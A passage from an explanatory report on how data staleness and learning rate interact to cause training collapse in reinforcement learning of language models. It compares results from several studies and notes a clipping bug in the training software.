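| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

Models trained with GAC learned from data just as old as those trained with plain GRPO, so the old data evidently still contained nearly everything the models needed. Most of the harm came from how the updates used it. The direction of the updates is less clearly the cause, because shrinking and skipping updates also makes the model change more slowly. A lower learning rate, the setting that determines the size of each update, might have had the same benefit.

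Song and colleagues tested the learning rate directly. They copied the latest weights to the model that generated the runs only once every S updates, and trained two small Llama models on the MATH collection with different values of S and the learning rate η. Both models collapsed under exactly the same settings. For the larger one, with 3 billion parameters, the researchers also tested some lower rates:

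| Updates between refreshes, S | Highest rate that stayed stable | Lowest rate that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Song and colleagues conclude that the highest stable rate falls roughly as 1/S. Their results are consistent with this, but the rates they tested are so far apart that the highest stable rate at S = 32 could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half of that at S = 8, where the rule predicts a quarter.

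The product of lag and learning rate should matter because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, keeps the size of each step roughly proportional to the learning rate. How far the policy can move between refreshes then depends on both the number of updates and the rate. Song and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the policy changes, that the error from using old data is at most proportional to this distance. A lag of 16 updates at a low learning rate can therefore be safer than a lag of 8 at a high one.

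In runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate but not on S. Collapse came at update 32 with a rate of 10⁻⁶ and at update 320 with a rate of 10⁻⁷. This pattern is less exact than it appears, because the researchers could detect a collapse only at a refresh. With S = 32, a model that failed at update 5 and one that failed at update 30 would both be recorded as failing at update 32. The pattern also differs from the results of Xu and colleagues, whose models collapsed sooner when the lag was longer. The theory that Song and colleagues propose is consistent with both results, because the lag can affect the timing until the model's drift reaches full speed.

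Unstable runs often improved before they collapsed, so a rising reward doesn't mean the settings are safe. Similarity between updates was also an unreliable warning, because near the limit it could stay as low as in a stable run until just before the collapse. Lowering the rate far enough seemed to prevent collapse rather than postpone it. Four runs with S = 32 and rates of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ or less lasted about 1,400 updates, more than twice as long as the collapse pattern would predict.

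### An analogy with the shop

In the shop, the strongest safe correction is roughly inversely proportional to the delay, and the highest safe learning rate in these training runs seems to follow the same pattern. In both cases, each change is based on information that doesn't yet include the effects of other recent changes.

This is only an analogy. Song and colleagues derive their limit from a different model, in which old data keep pushing the policy further in the direction it has recently moved. The shop's stock swings back and forth because each correction opposes the last error. Even if the same inverse relationship holds in both cases, the shop's formula can't predict a safe learning rate.

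### How far the studies conflict

The studies count lag in different units. In the DORA experiments, each new version of the policy came after 16 updates, so data one version old were at least 16 updates old. Xu and colleagues saw collapse at a lag of 8. Less lag in DORA therefore can't explain the disagreement. Other differences, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the treatment of old data, must explain at least part of it.

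*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) gives another reason not to compare lags alone. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school maths problems with a much higher learning rate and longer gaps between refreshes. The table shows Pan's results for GRPO without a working correction beside some of Song and colleagues' results. The product S × η is in millionths.

| Model | S | Learning rate | S × η | Result |
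|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 | Stable for about 1,400 updates |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 | Collapsed at update 320 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 | Stable for about 800 updates |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 | Collapsed at update 320 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | No collapse in 100 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 192 | Fell sharply after update 80 |

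Pan's model trained for 100 updates without collapsing, at 40 times the product that made the Llama models collapse. It may not have stayed stable much longer, since one run with S = 64 reached 82% accuracy and then fell to 72% by update 300. But if the Llama pattern held at this learning rate, the model would have collapsed by about update 16, so the limit doesn't carry over from one setup to another. In Song and colleagues' theory, noisier updates raise the limit. Pan's batches were a sixteenth of the size, which would make the updates about four times as noisy if nothing else differed, but that would explain only a small part of the gap.

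Even in Pan's most extreme setting, S = 96, correcting for old data prevented a collapse. Uncorrected GRPO finished at 10–28% accuracy, but the model finished at 76–79% when Pan weighted tokens by their importance ratios, capped at 2.

Pan also found that faults in the test software had distorted the original comparison. The software calculated r from the updated model's own probabilities instead of those of the model that had produced the data, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the clipping never took effect. In a separate setup, the software trained on the first batch for 33 updates in a row, after which the reward of the model with importance weights fell to zero. When every update used a new batch of the same age, the reward reached 0.70, which suggests that most of the apparent harm from old data in that setup came from repeating the data.

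The clipping fault matters for the other studies too. Song and colleagues used the same training software, verl, and also made one update per batch. If they used the same setting as Pan, the limit they found for collapse applies to GRPO with no correction. A developer could check for the fault by comparing r with the probabilities recorded when the model generated the runs.

### Lag in runs that take hours

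Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where even a long answer takes minutes. Each DORA training step took about 15 minutes on 64 GPUs. At that pace, a ten-hour Vending-Bench run would span 40 steps, far more than the three versions that Hu and colleagues allowed in their tests. Their system would have to pause until the run finished, losing much of the gain in speed.

Some systems instead let a newer version of the policy take over a run in progress. This keeps the later steps fresh, but no single policy then produced the whole run. Hu and colleagues show that this adds another bias if the developer judges an early step as though the policy that took it had also taken all the later ones. A developer could also accept the lag and lower the learning rate. If the highest safe rate does fall in proportion to the lag, a system that made its data four times as old would have to cut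 the rate to a quarter. The model might then learn no faster than before unless the system also processed runs at least four times as quickly.
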